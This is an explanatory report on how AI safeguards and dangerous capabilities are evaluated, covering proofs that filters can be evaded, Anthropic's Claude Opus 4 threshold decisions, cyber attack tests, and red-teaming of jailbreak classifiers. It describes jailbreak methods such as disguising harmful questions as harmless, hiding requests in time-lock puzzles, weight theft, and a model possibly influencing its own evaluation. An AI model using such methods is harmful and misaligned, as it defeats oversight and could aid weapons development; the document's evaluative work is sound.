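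Rando and colleagues explain that jailbreaks have no equivalent. A language model should never give out certain content, whatever the prompt, so there is no original prompt around which to define a neighbourhood, and the attacker may write anything. Distance in text is also a poor guide to meaning, because adding "not" to an instruction reverses its meaning, while a complete paraphrase can leave it unchanged.

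The outcome is just as hard to determine, so researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. That model can be wrong, and a defence that uses a filter similar to the judge may score almost perfectly because both miss the same harmful answers. People without expert knowledge also struggle to say whether a set of bomb-making instructions would work.

Rando and colleagues argue that harmful output is hard to rule out because the same knowledge can take many forms, including pieces that are harmless separately. They are replying to the argument that jailbreaks are an easier problem than attacks on image classifiers, since a language model only has to avoid a certain kind of output in every context, whereas a classifier must still recognise real cats. They acknowledge that researchers could study deliberately limited versions of the problem, such as jailbreaks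 that change only part of a sentence, and they favour this for scientific progress, but solving such a version would not make a real system secure.

### What no filter can promise

Developers might instead leave the model unchanged and put filters around it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that there are models for which no efficient filter on prompts can work. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way of hiding a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. A puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with extra computers. A filter with too little time to solve it cannot tell a prompt that hides a harmful request in a puzzle from an innocent prompt, but the model has enough time to solve the puzzle and respond.

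The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to its internals, and that innocent prompts are varied. It shows only that, for any such source of innocent prompts, *some* model defeats every fast filter, and Ball and colleagues concede that the one they construct may be contrived. They defend the assumption about speed by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model would cost about as much to run and would need safeguards of its own. In defence of contrived examples, they point out that in 2016 a thief took over $60 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum through a flaw that people had regarded as theoretical.

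A second theorem concerns filters on answers. For some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and also that neither the filter nor the model has access to the true measure of harm. The result matters less where harm is easy to recognise, because a filter is then easy to build. Ball and colleagues have in mind harder cases, such as a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain clients.

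The two theorems rule out a guarantee that would cover every model, but neither shows that filters fail on any model now in use. People therefore still have to test each filter, including those in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, to find out how often it fails.

### Proofs for language models

Several groups have nevertheless tried to adapt smoothing to text. A defence called SmoothLLM alters random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack stops working once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because attacks' success rate declines gradually instead of dropping to zero. It uses data from known attacks to derive a new bound that allows for some remaining chance of success. This bound is more realistic, but it will overstate the protection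 if future attacks are less fragile than those in the data.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a model withstands any attack that changes only a limited number of elements in the prompt. In the paper's experiments, the success rate of one class of automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The proof does not cover attacks that rewrite the whole request. The 1.2% is an ordinary test result, like the near-zero rates reported for other defences before Nasr and colleagues tested them.

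*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that disrupts a prompt and then repairs it before the model answers. The paper proves a bound on the probability that smoothing defences of this general kind succeed, along with requirements on how strong the disruption must be. A developer would still need to know that real attacks meet the bound's conditions.

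Proof is more promising when it concerns what a model can do to other systems. If an assistant reads an email containing planted instructions to send money, a separate monitoring program can check whether the user authorised the payment, however persuasive the instructions are. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing such monitors against attackers who know their rules. It argues that if the monitors fail as earlier defences did, the field is repeating its mistake.

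*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a proof about authorisation with measurements of the model's text. Adaptive attackers tried 12 times to get an unauthorised action through and failed every time, as the proof implied they must. The paper has no such proof for the text, only a measured success rate of 94% against a fixed set of attacks. The proof is therefore useful if the danger is an unauthorised payment, but not if someone wants instructions for a weapon, because they need only the text.

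## Claude Opus 4 and a capability that could not be ruled out

Even if a single success proves that a model has a dangerous ability, a developer may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, its most advanced model at the time. The company grouped its protections into numbered AI Safety Levels, and Opus 4 was the first model it released under level 3, which added classifiers aimed at biological weapons and tighter security for the model's files. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections.

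Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. Anthropic measured this help against what people could have achieved with the tools available in 2023, and it focused on biological agents that could cause a pandemic.

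Anthropic's policy required level 3 protections if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. To release Opus 4 with the older protections, Anthropic would have had to support the claim that the model could not give significant help.

### Between ruling out and ruling in

In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic distinguished "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A rule-out test uses a task that a model with the dangerous capability should manage, so failure suggests that the model lacks the capability. A rule-in test uses a harder task, and a model that reliably passes probably has the capability. Anthropic ran mostly rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are more difficult to run and usually involve human volunteers.

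A model can do too well for the rule-out tests without clearly passing a rule-in test, and Opus 4 ended up in this position:

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Opus 4's result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning to acquire a bioweapon, with and without the model | Up to 2.8 times the unaided score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% |
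| Long virology task 2 | Same lines | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| 33 questions on bioweapons | Match or beat experts on 27 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that passes screening and still assembles | Do both for one pathogen | Never did both |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Three of four |

On the first virology task, Opus 4 cleared even the rule-in threshold, though both virology scores are based on the model's best of five attempts. Anthropic took the result as a reason for more concern rather than as proof. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte had questioned the model for three days, with and without its safeguards. They found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers. According to Anthropic, some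 outside testers thought Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. However, it did slightly worse than two earlier Claude models on the bioweapons questions.

TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying its modelling suggested that it "might be possible" for someone to use the model to synthesise something like COVID. Anthropic had not ruled out the danger, though it was not certain of it.

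### The uplift trial

The closest Anthropic came to measuring the threshold itself was a controlled trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

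The group without a model scored 25% ± 13% on average. The group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and a group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42% ± 11%. Every participant made at least one critical mistake. The average score with Opus 4 was 2.53 times the average without a model. This was below the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule the capability out.

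That was a reasonable judgment with groups this small. If the ±13 points are the standard deviation of individual scores and each group had nine people, a rough 95% range for the true multiple is about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. In that case, Anthropic would have needed more than 100 people in each group for a range around 2.53 to exclude 2.8. If the ±13 points instead describe the uncertainty in the averages, the range is even wider.

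No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper line against this control group. People without the model averaged 25%, so even perfect scores in the other group would have been only four times as high, and the criterion required five times. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a gain of 80 percentage points, but the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore have helped to clear Opus 4, but could not have shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

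Even so, Anthropic was doing more than its competitors. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists no such trial for any of the other six.

### Why one good plan would not have been enough

If one participant had used Opus 4 to write a flawless plan, this would have shown that the participant and the model could write such a plan together. But the participant might have been able to write it alone, and the plan might still have failed in a laboratory. Because the threshold concerns uplift, testers need to compare people who use the model with people who don't, with enough people in each group to average out differences in talent.

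The decisive experiment would be to recruit novices, give half of them the model, and count how many in each half produced a working weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use proxies such as written plans, quizzes and computer-based design tasks.

Proxies can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Writing a plan does not require anyone to obtain materials, handle them competently or keep going after a failed attempt. Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had already beaten the experts' average on the virology questions with images, yet Anthropic had judged it sufficiently far below the threshold.

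They can also make the model look safer. Real attackers could spend months with it instead of two days. Most of the experts Anthropic surveyed thought hands-on skill was important, but some suspected that people overstate it as a barrier. If they are right, good written advice matters more than sceptics assume. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and its best estimates depended on a probabilistic model.

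### An attack that testers can watch

Testers can observe a cyberattack directly by building a network and letting the model attack it. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, did this with a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. In one set of tests, the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

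Real attacks involve many such steps in sequence, so the institute also built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

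The model completely took over this network in three of ten attempts, which proves that it can. The seven failures matter only for estimating how often it succeeds, and ten attempts measure that poorly (the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%). The institute did not need a control group, because the model carried out the attack by itself. The institute also did not need experts to grade a plan, because it could see how far the attack had got.

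The institute's testers directed Mythos Preview to attack a simulated network and gave it access to that network. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off security alerts. The testers concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems once someone had given it network access. They could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. A threshold that mentions well-defended systems therefore needs a demonstration on such systems, as OpenAI later provided for Astra.

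### How hard the testers tried

Mythos Preview failed on the institute's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. That failure was much harder to interpret than the success. The model got stuck in the office-computing part of the network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Even ten failures in ten independent attempts would be consistent with a success rate as high as 26%.

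A newer version of the same model soon did better. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that it solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The earlier version may really have lacked the capability. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also distinguishes an early internal version from a much stronger one that went to Anthropic's partners in April, so anyone claiming that Mythos Preview cannot do something has to specify which version.

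A model may also fail a test because the testers did not draw out its full ability, which researchers call under-elicitation. In some of its tests, the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per task to keep results comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time.

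Anthropic has made mistakes of this kind. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its safety policy, it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. With Opus 4, the company used helpful-only versions in some tests, but the final model, with its safeguards, scored higher than these versions on the first virology task.

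Whether testers should use a model's average score or its best score depends on whether an attacker could recognize the best answer. On a set of questions about creative biology, Anthropic found that Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1 but reached 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic regarded the average as the fairer measure, because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. In cybersecurity, the best attempt is often the one that matters, because a hacker can usually tell whether an attack worked.

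### The next threshold up

Anthropic treated Opus 4 as though it had crossed the threshold, so it did not have to show that the model fell short of it. But the policy still required the company to determine that the model did not need the stricter protections of level 4. The relevant weapons threshold, CBRN-4, concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 was far below it. On four of six computational biology tasks, for instance, the model scored clearly below the rule-out line.

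That confidence had weakened by the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out two thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. The company repeated the warning for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and added on 10 February that ruling out AI R&D-4 in particular required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

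A model reaches AI R&D-4, a threshold unrelated to weapons, if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic could easily rule this out only for models that scored below certain levels on its tests. Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those levels, so the company also asked 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could do the whole job. Anthropic then asked 16 employees about Opus 4.6, and again none thought so. METR's outside review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, concluded that the capability determination for Opus 4.6 rested mainly on this survey, because the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

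People who work with a model every day are worth asking about its capabilities, but they have seen only how it performs with the software they have used around it, which developers call scaffolding. Some of the 16 thought that Opus 4.6 might already be close to the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's score with Anthropic's standard scaffold.

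To avoid depending on these judgments, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed AI R&D-4. It had taken the same kind of precaution with Opus 4.

CBRN-4 was hard to assess partly because state weapons programmes are secret. The threshold was the ability to raise a second-tier state programme to the level of a first-tier one, and Anthropic knew too little about such programmes to say with confidence what kind of help would make the difference. The test results were also mixed. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 across a range of biology tasks but was slightly less helpful in a trial with experts.

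Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. A model with hidden aims could in principle use such access to influence its own evaluation. The company found no evidence of such aims and did not consider the risk significant in this case. If the risk became significant, a low score on a dangerous-capability test would be much weaker evidence that the model lacked the capability.

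Later that month, in a review of its policy, Anthropic said that capability levels set in advance had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained substantially unsure whether they had passed it. The thresholds were partly meant to help Anthropic persuade other companies and governments to act, and this uncertainty also weakened its case.

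Some of the ambiguity came from the wording. The rewritten policy of February 2026 referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either that AI systems would improve twice as fast or that each researcher would become twice as productive, which may be very different amounts of change. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. In May, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

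Recent system cards contain both positive and negative judgments. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research and was not close to replacing its research staff. In September, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. It had left a similar question open for Opus 4. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon.

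MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that the second judgment depended mostly on the model's failure to supply expert-level ideas, strategic judgment and reliable technical advice in red-teaming. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions, which share one underlying model. Fable is available to the public with strong biology and cyber safeguards, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos.

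### What one success can settle

It is easy to show that a model has a capability only when the threshold is something testers can have the model do and then check. How easy it is depends more on the wording of the threshold than on the field. If a cyber threshold had referred to significant help for novice hackers, the institute would have had to compare groups of novices with and without the model, and three complete takeovers would not have settled the question. If Anthropic's biological threshold had been a score above 80% on the first virology task, Opus 4 would plainly have crossed it.

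But a score on one task is a poor guide to whether novices could build a weapon. In biology, it is hard for a developer to set a threshold that closely matches the feared harm and that a single success would show has been crossed. A threshold that matches the harm more closely takes trials and judgment to apply.

Showing that a capability is absent requires the same kind of negative evidence as showing that safeguards are adequate. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, *d* becomes the probability that testers would have brought out the capability if the model had it. Capability testers have some advantages over a red team attacking a finished product. They can remove the safeguards and spend heavily on computing, and no defender is patching the model against them. But they still have to anticipate what many more people, with better scaffolding and more time, will get the model to do after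 release.

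## The argument that Claude Opus 4's safeguards were enough

By releasing Claude Opus 4 as though it had crossed the weapons threshold, Anthropic took on the job of arguing that its safeguards were good enough for a model that had. The argument appears in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the public version of a longer internal document. The company's policy required measures that "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and it set seven criteria for showing this:

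| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat modelling | That it had mapped the ways to misuse the model well enough | A summary, with the details kept internal |
| Defence in depth | That each layer could catch what earlier ones missed | Refusal training, classifiers, and ways of noticing a breach |
| Red-teaming | That realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get consistent, greatly useful help | Tests of earlier classifiers and of near-final ones |
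| Rapid remediation | That it would find and fix breaches before they meaningfully helped an attacker | An experiment in retraining |
| Monitoring | What evidence, specified in advance, would show acceptable risk | A list of things to watch, and a yearly review |
| Trusted users | That people exempt from the classifiers were under equivalent controls | A description of how it vets them |
| Third-party environments | That the model met the criteria on partners' platforms too | Internal documents only |

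### What "robust" means

Anthropic acknowledged that people could reasonably read this standard in more than one way. It took "robust" to mean that it must identify the most likely ways in which AI could help individuals obtain and use these weapons, and put "significant obstacles" in their way. When Anthropic made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them, and it understood the standard as a promise to end that.

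A stricter reading would have required Anthropic to guard against unlikely routes too, or to stop every attack through the likely ones. Anthropic rejected this reading because the same policy calls for monitoring and rapid repair, which make sense only if some attacks get through, and because the drawbacks of extremely restrictive measures could outweigh their benefits. These are fair reasons not to demand perfection. But "significant obstacles" is also a weaker standard than the red-teaming criterion's "highly unlikely", since an obstacle can be significant even if 1% or 5% of the people who work at it for a week get past it.

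Anthropic set no numerical target. It argued that nobody has established how often AI would help someone build such a weapon, and that there are no solid real-world statistics for estimating the risk. Its caution is understandable, because applying a limit like the one-in-ten-million yearly chance that Buhl and colleagues sketched would have required a long chain of guesses. But without a target, no red-team result would clearly have counted as a failure.

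### How the classifiers work

Anthropic expected that a novice would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. It therefore worried most about universal jailbreaks that leave the quality of the model's answers largely intact. The new protections often stop someone from extracting a single well-known fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin, but Anthropic did not design them for that purpose.

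The main new protection was a pair of language models used as classifiers, one to read the user's prompt and one to read Opus 4's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train them. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, such as explaining high-school chemistry (permitted) and purifying restricted chemicals (forbidden). A model without safeguards then writes large numbers of questions and answers of each kind. Language models translate and paraphrase these, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. The developers train the classifiers on the results, along with a stock of harmless examples that teaches them what not to block.

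After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a sample of the prompts that their red team had written. A model without safeguards gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. The figure is this low because the testers had often disguised their questions so heavily that they were no longer asking for anything dangerous. Refusal training reduced the share only to 14%. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Against people who know about jailbreaks, the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction in harmful answers.

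At first, Opus 4's classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic backed them up with slower monitoring of past conversations, rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for anyone who reported a universal jailbreak, and outside firms that watched forums and black markets.

### Two groups of testers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to their red-teaming study, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype safeguard on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's figure of "over 3,000" hours comes from the lower end of that interval.

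None of the 113 jailbreak reports showed the model answering all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no tester got more than six, even with all of that tester's reports combined. Since all 183 testers failed, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 1.6% on the success rate of similar people making a similar effort.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made the product nearly useless. One reported attack also appeared to succeed, but Anthropic traced this to a fault in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this against the classifiers, although an attacker would still have received the text.

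In February 2025, Anthropic opened a second test to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, 13,960 people tried it and 339 got past the first question. Four participants answered all eight, all on the sixth or seventh day. Anthropic estimates that the four spent an average of 50 hours each, and none spent less than 33. Even people who had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the eighth.

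Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks clearly universal and another borderline. The other two participants had answered every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

### From 339 people to 10,000

Four successes among 339 people is a rate of 1.18%. If that rate is typical, about 118 of 10,000 comparable attackers would succeed. Because four is a small number to generalise from, the 95% range for the rate is wide, from about 0.3% to 3%, or roughly 30 to 300 successes. If only the clearly universal jailbreak counts, the best estimate is about 30.

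The choice of denominator matters even more. Dividing by all 13,960 participants gives about three successes in 10,000, but most of those people never got past the first question, and many may have tried it out of curiosity. The 339 were not all persistent attackers either. They spent about 3,700 hours in total, an average of 11 hours each, so at most 112 of them could have spent 33 hours, the least that any winner needed. Among people who kept going for that long, at least 3.6% succeeded, or 360 in 10,000. This assumes that Anthropic estimated both sets of hours in comparable ways. Some of those who failed might also have succeeded with a second week. The rate among people who kept going is the most relevant one, because the standard is about "persistent attempts".

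None of these rates is a forecast, because neither group of testers was a random sample of the people who might want such a weapon. Anthropic chose the first group from 800 applicants, partly for "demonstrated ethical judgment". The second group was whoever heard about the challenge and chose to try it, including skilled people attracted by prizes of $10,000 and $20,000.

In some ways, real attackers would have a harder time than the testers. An automated grader told the testers whether each answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week of testing, but in real use it could have updated them.

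In other ways, real attackers would have an easier time. They could work for months, buy a method from someone else, or use AI models that did not exist in early 2025. Their questions might also be easier. In the first study, more than 30 reports included a passing answer to the easiest question, but only four included one to the hardest.

Anthropic does see some real attackers. In September, Anthropic (2026) described the most notable misuse it had disrupted since December 2025, including biological misuse. These cases are a biased sample in a different way, because they leave out the attackers Anthropic didn't notice.

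Building a weapon takes much more than a successful jailbreak, and nearly everyone who finds a jailbreak will have no wish to build a weapon. But if one of the 118 posts the method online, the other 9,882 no longer need 33 hours to find one. How long a published method keeps working therefore matters at least as much as the success rate.

### Attacks that people had already tried

Neither group attacked the system that Anthropic deployed, which is the biggest weakness in this evidence and one that Anthropic acknowledged. Opus 4's classifiers were smaller than the ones in the studies, and Anthropic had set them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be less robust. The public challenge also concerned chemical weapons, which Opus 4's classifiers did not cover at first.

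To connect the old results to the new system, Anthropic collected attacks that had worked on an early version and ran them through the near-final classifiers, which blocked 98.3% of them. The older system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of the same attacks. The near-final classifiers also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions.

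These are good results against known attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' results with adaptive attacks are a reason not to assume that the safeguards will do as well in future. The 99.7% is also an average, as Astra's refusal rate was, so it does not show whether the 30 or so prompts that got through shared a method that an attacker could reuse.

The classifiers also blocked every item from Anthropic's own trial of biological attack planning, 72.3% of the virology questions with images, and 64.6% of WMDP, a public set of questions on weapons-related knowledge. The last two sets leave out the most dangerous questions, and blocking everything in them would have meant blocking a good deal of ordinary biology, so the lower figures are not failures.

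The test closest to the real product was a pre-launch bounty programme in which Anthropic used the new classifiers to protect Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model. In this programme and other red-teaming, people found several ways to extract relevant information, though in most cases the answers were much worse than an unprotected model's. Anthropic said it had an effective fix for each. The case for the safeguards therefore depended on how quickly Anthropic could fix the weaknesses that testers found.

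Its evidence for this was an experiment on about 16,000 prompts from the first red-teaming study, which Anthropic split into an earlier and a later half. It had a language model write many variations on the attacks in the earlier half, then trained a new classifier on them. The retraining cut the success rate of attacks from the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days. The retraining also raised the false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

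Splitting the prompts by date was sensible, because a developer also has to use past attacks to prepare for later ones. But the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier, so they had no chance to adapt to the retrained one. The experiment shows that Anthropic can quickly block attacks that resemble ones it already knows. To find out how long such a repair lasts, Anthropic would have had to let the testers attack the retrained classifier.

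### What a jailbreak does to the answers

Anthropic also argued that a jailbreak often makes the model less useful. A prompt complicated enough to confuse a classifier can confuse the model too, and the answer may be garbled or disguised.

In the public challenge, Anthropic scored answers by counting how many key details they contained. Across the eight questions, successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points and the unprotected model averaged 7.0. But the pass mark averaged 4.4, and Anthropic acknowledged that participants probably moved on as soon as they passed. Their scores therefore mostly reflect where they stopped, and a participant who wanted better answers might have got them. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the unprotected model's.

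A later test on Opus 4 itself avoids this problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave the model difficult science questions with and without two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with the other. The drop varies a lot between jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded that attackers could probably find ones that reduce accuracy less.

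Anthropic's most direct evidence was a small trial, which it labelled preliminary and put in an appendix. It asked 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups. Anthropic found no statistically significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet search group, even though the jailbreak group got an extra day because of technical problems.

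This is the right kind of experiment because it measures how much help gets past the safeguards, not how many prompts do, but it was very small. If scores varied about as much as they seem to have in Anthropic's similar trial of Opus 4, with a standard deviation of around 13 percentage points, a comparison between two groups of eight would miss a true gain of 10 points more often than not. The trial makes it unlikely that this jailbreak gave people nearly as much help as an unprotected model would. It does not rule out a modest benefit, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as harmless.

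### Seven routes to a weapon

To argue that the safeguards were sufficient overall, Anthropic went through seven ways in which someone might get sustained help from the model:

| Route | Anthropic's judgement | Main support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. A publicly known universal jailbreak | Available on one day in five to ten, or less | Red-teaming, the retraining experiment and a forecast |
| 2. A jailbreak that the attacker finds alone | Unlikely | Red-teaming, and an assumption that others would soon find it too |
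| 3. A secret jailbreak from someone else | Unlikely | Reasoning about black markets |
| 4. Misuse of a trusted user's exemption | Unlikely | A description of the vetting |
| 5. Theft of the model by the attacker | Very challenging for the vast majority of attackers | A description of the security measures |
| 6. Theft by someone who then shares the model | Unlikely | The same, and an expectation that Anthropic would notice |
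| 7. Questions that look harmless | Unlikely | The purpose for which it designed the classifiers |

Only the first two routes have much data behind them. For the seventh, Anthropic cited what it had designed the classifiers to do, which is not evidence that they do it. Its own red-teaming provided some evidence, which was not entirely reassuring. In the first study, rewording harmful questions to look harmless was one of the two main methods in the most successful reports, though Sharma and colleagues thought many of the resulting answers scored well without being very useful.

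Anthropic did not combine the seven judgements, and several unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. If "unlikely" means a 5% chance in a year for each of the last six routes, and the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works for somebody that year is about 26%.

Anthropic focused mostly on the first route, which it considered the most likely. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to generally be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It had some evidence that such jailbreaks were hard to find and that it could fix them quickly, but it did not calculate the figure from that evidence. If Anthropic took five days to fix each one, availability on one day in ten would mean about seven public jailbreaks a year, and one day in five would mean about 15.

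Between 37 and 73 days of access a year is tolerable only if attackers need help spread over weeks or months, so that a jailbreak that works for just a few days is of limited use to them. There is good reason to expect this, because people doing laboratory work run into problems they did not foresee. But an attacker could also ask dozens of questions in an afternoon. Anthropic accepted that a novice might draw up a detailed plan in a short time and then carry it out without the model. It thought this less likely but said it was "not in a position to have a confident view".

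An average of one day in ten also doesn't show whether the days are consecutive or spread out. A long project might fit within a single period of 37 days, but it would be interrupted repeatedly if the days were split into ten periods of three or four.

The forecast was still the most useful sentence for anyone who wanted to hold Anthropic to its argument, because it was the only claim about the finished system that later events could disprove.

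Routes 5 and 6 involve theft of the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could run the model without any classifiers, and Anthropic could not patch the stolen copy. Anthropic's standard required the model to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. Its evidence was mainly a description of its measures. It had added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights and a rule that a second person must approve each request for access. It also hired specialists to simulate attacks. None of this yields a figure like 4 in 339. A theft might also go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the thief has every reason to keep quiet. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the standard, which had explicitly excluded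 only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. A sophisticated insider was anyone who had continuing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but these are the employees best placed to copy the weights, and excluding them made the standard easier to meet without making the weights any safer.

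### What later tests found

Cunningham and colleagues reported on four generations of classifiers in January 2026. Testers in bounty programmes tried to get past each generation and obtain answers to eight questions about weapons. A jailbreak was "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

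| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers, as on Opus 4 at release | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

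Testers reported that the four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system took an average of 27 hours each to find. They found none in the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours. That version also refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic had largely fixed the excessive refusals that made the first prototype unusable.

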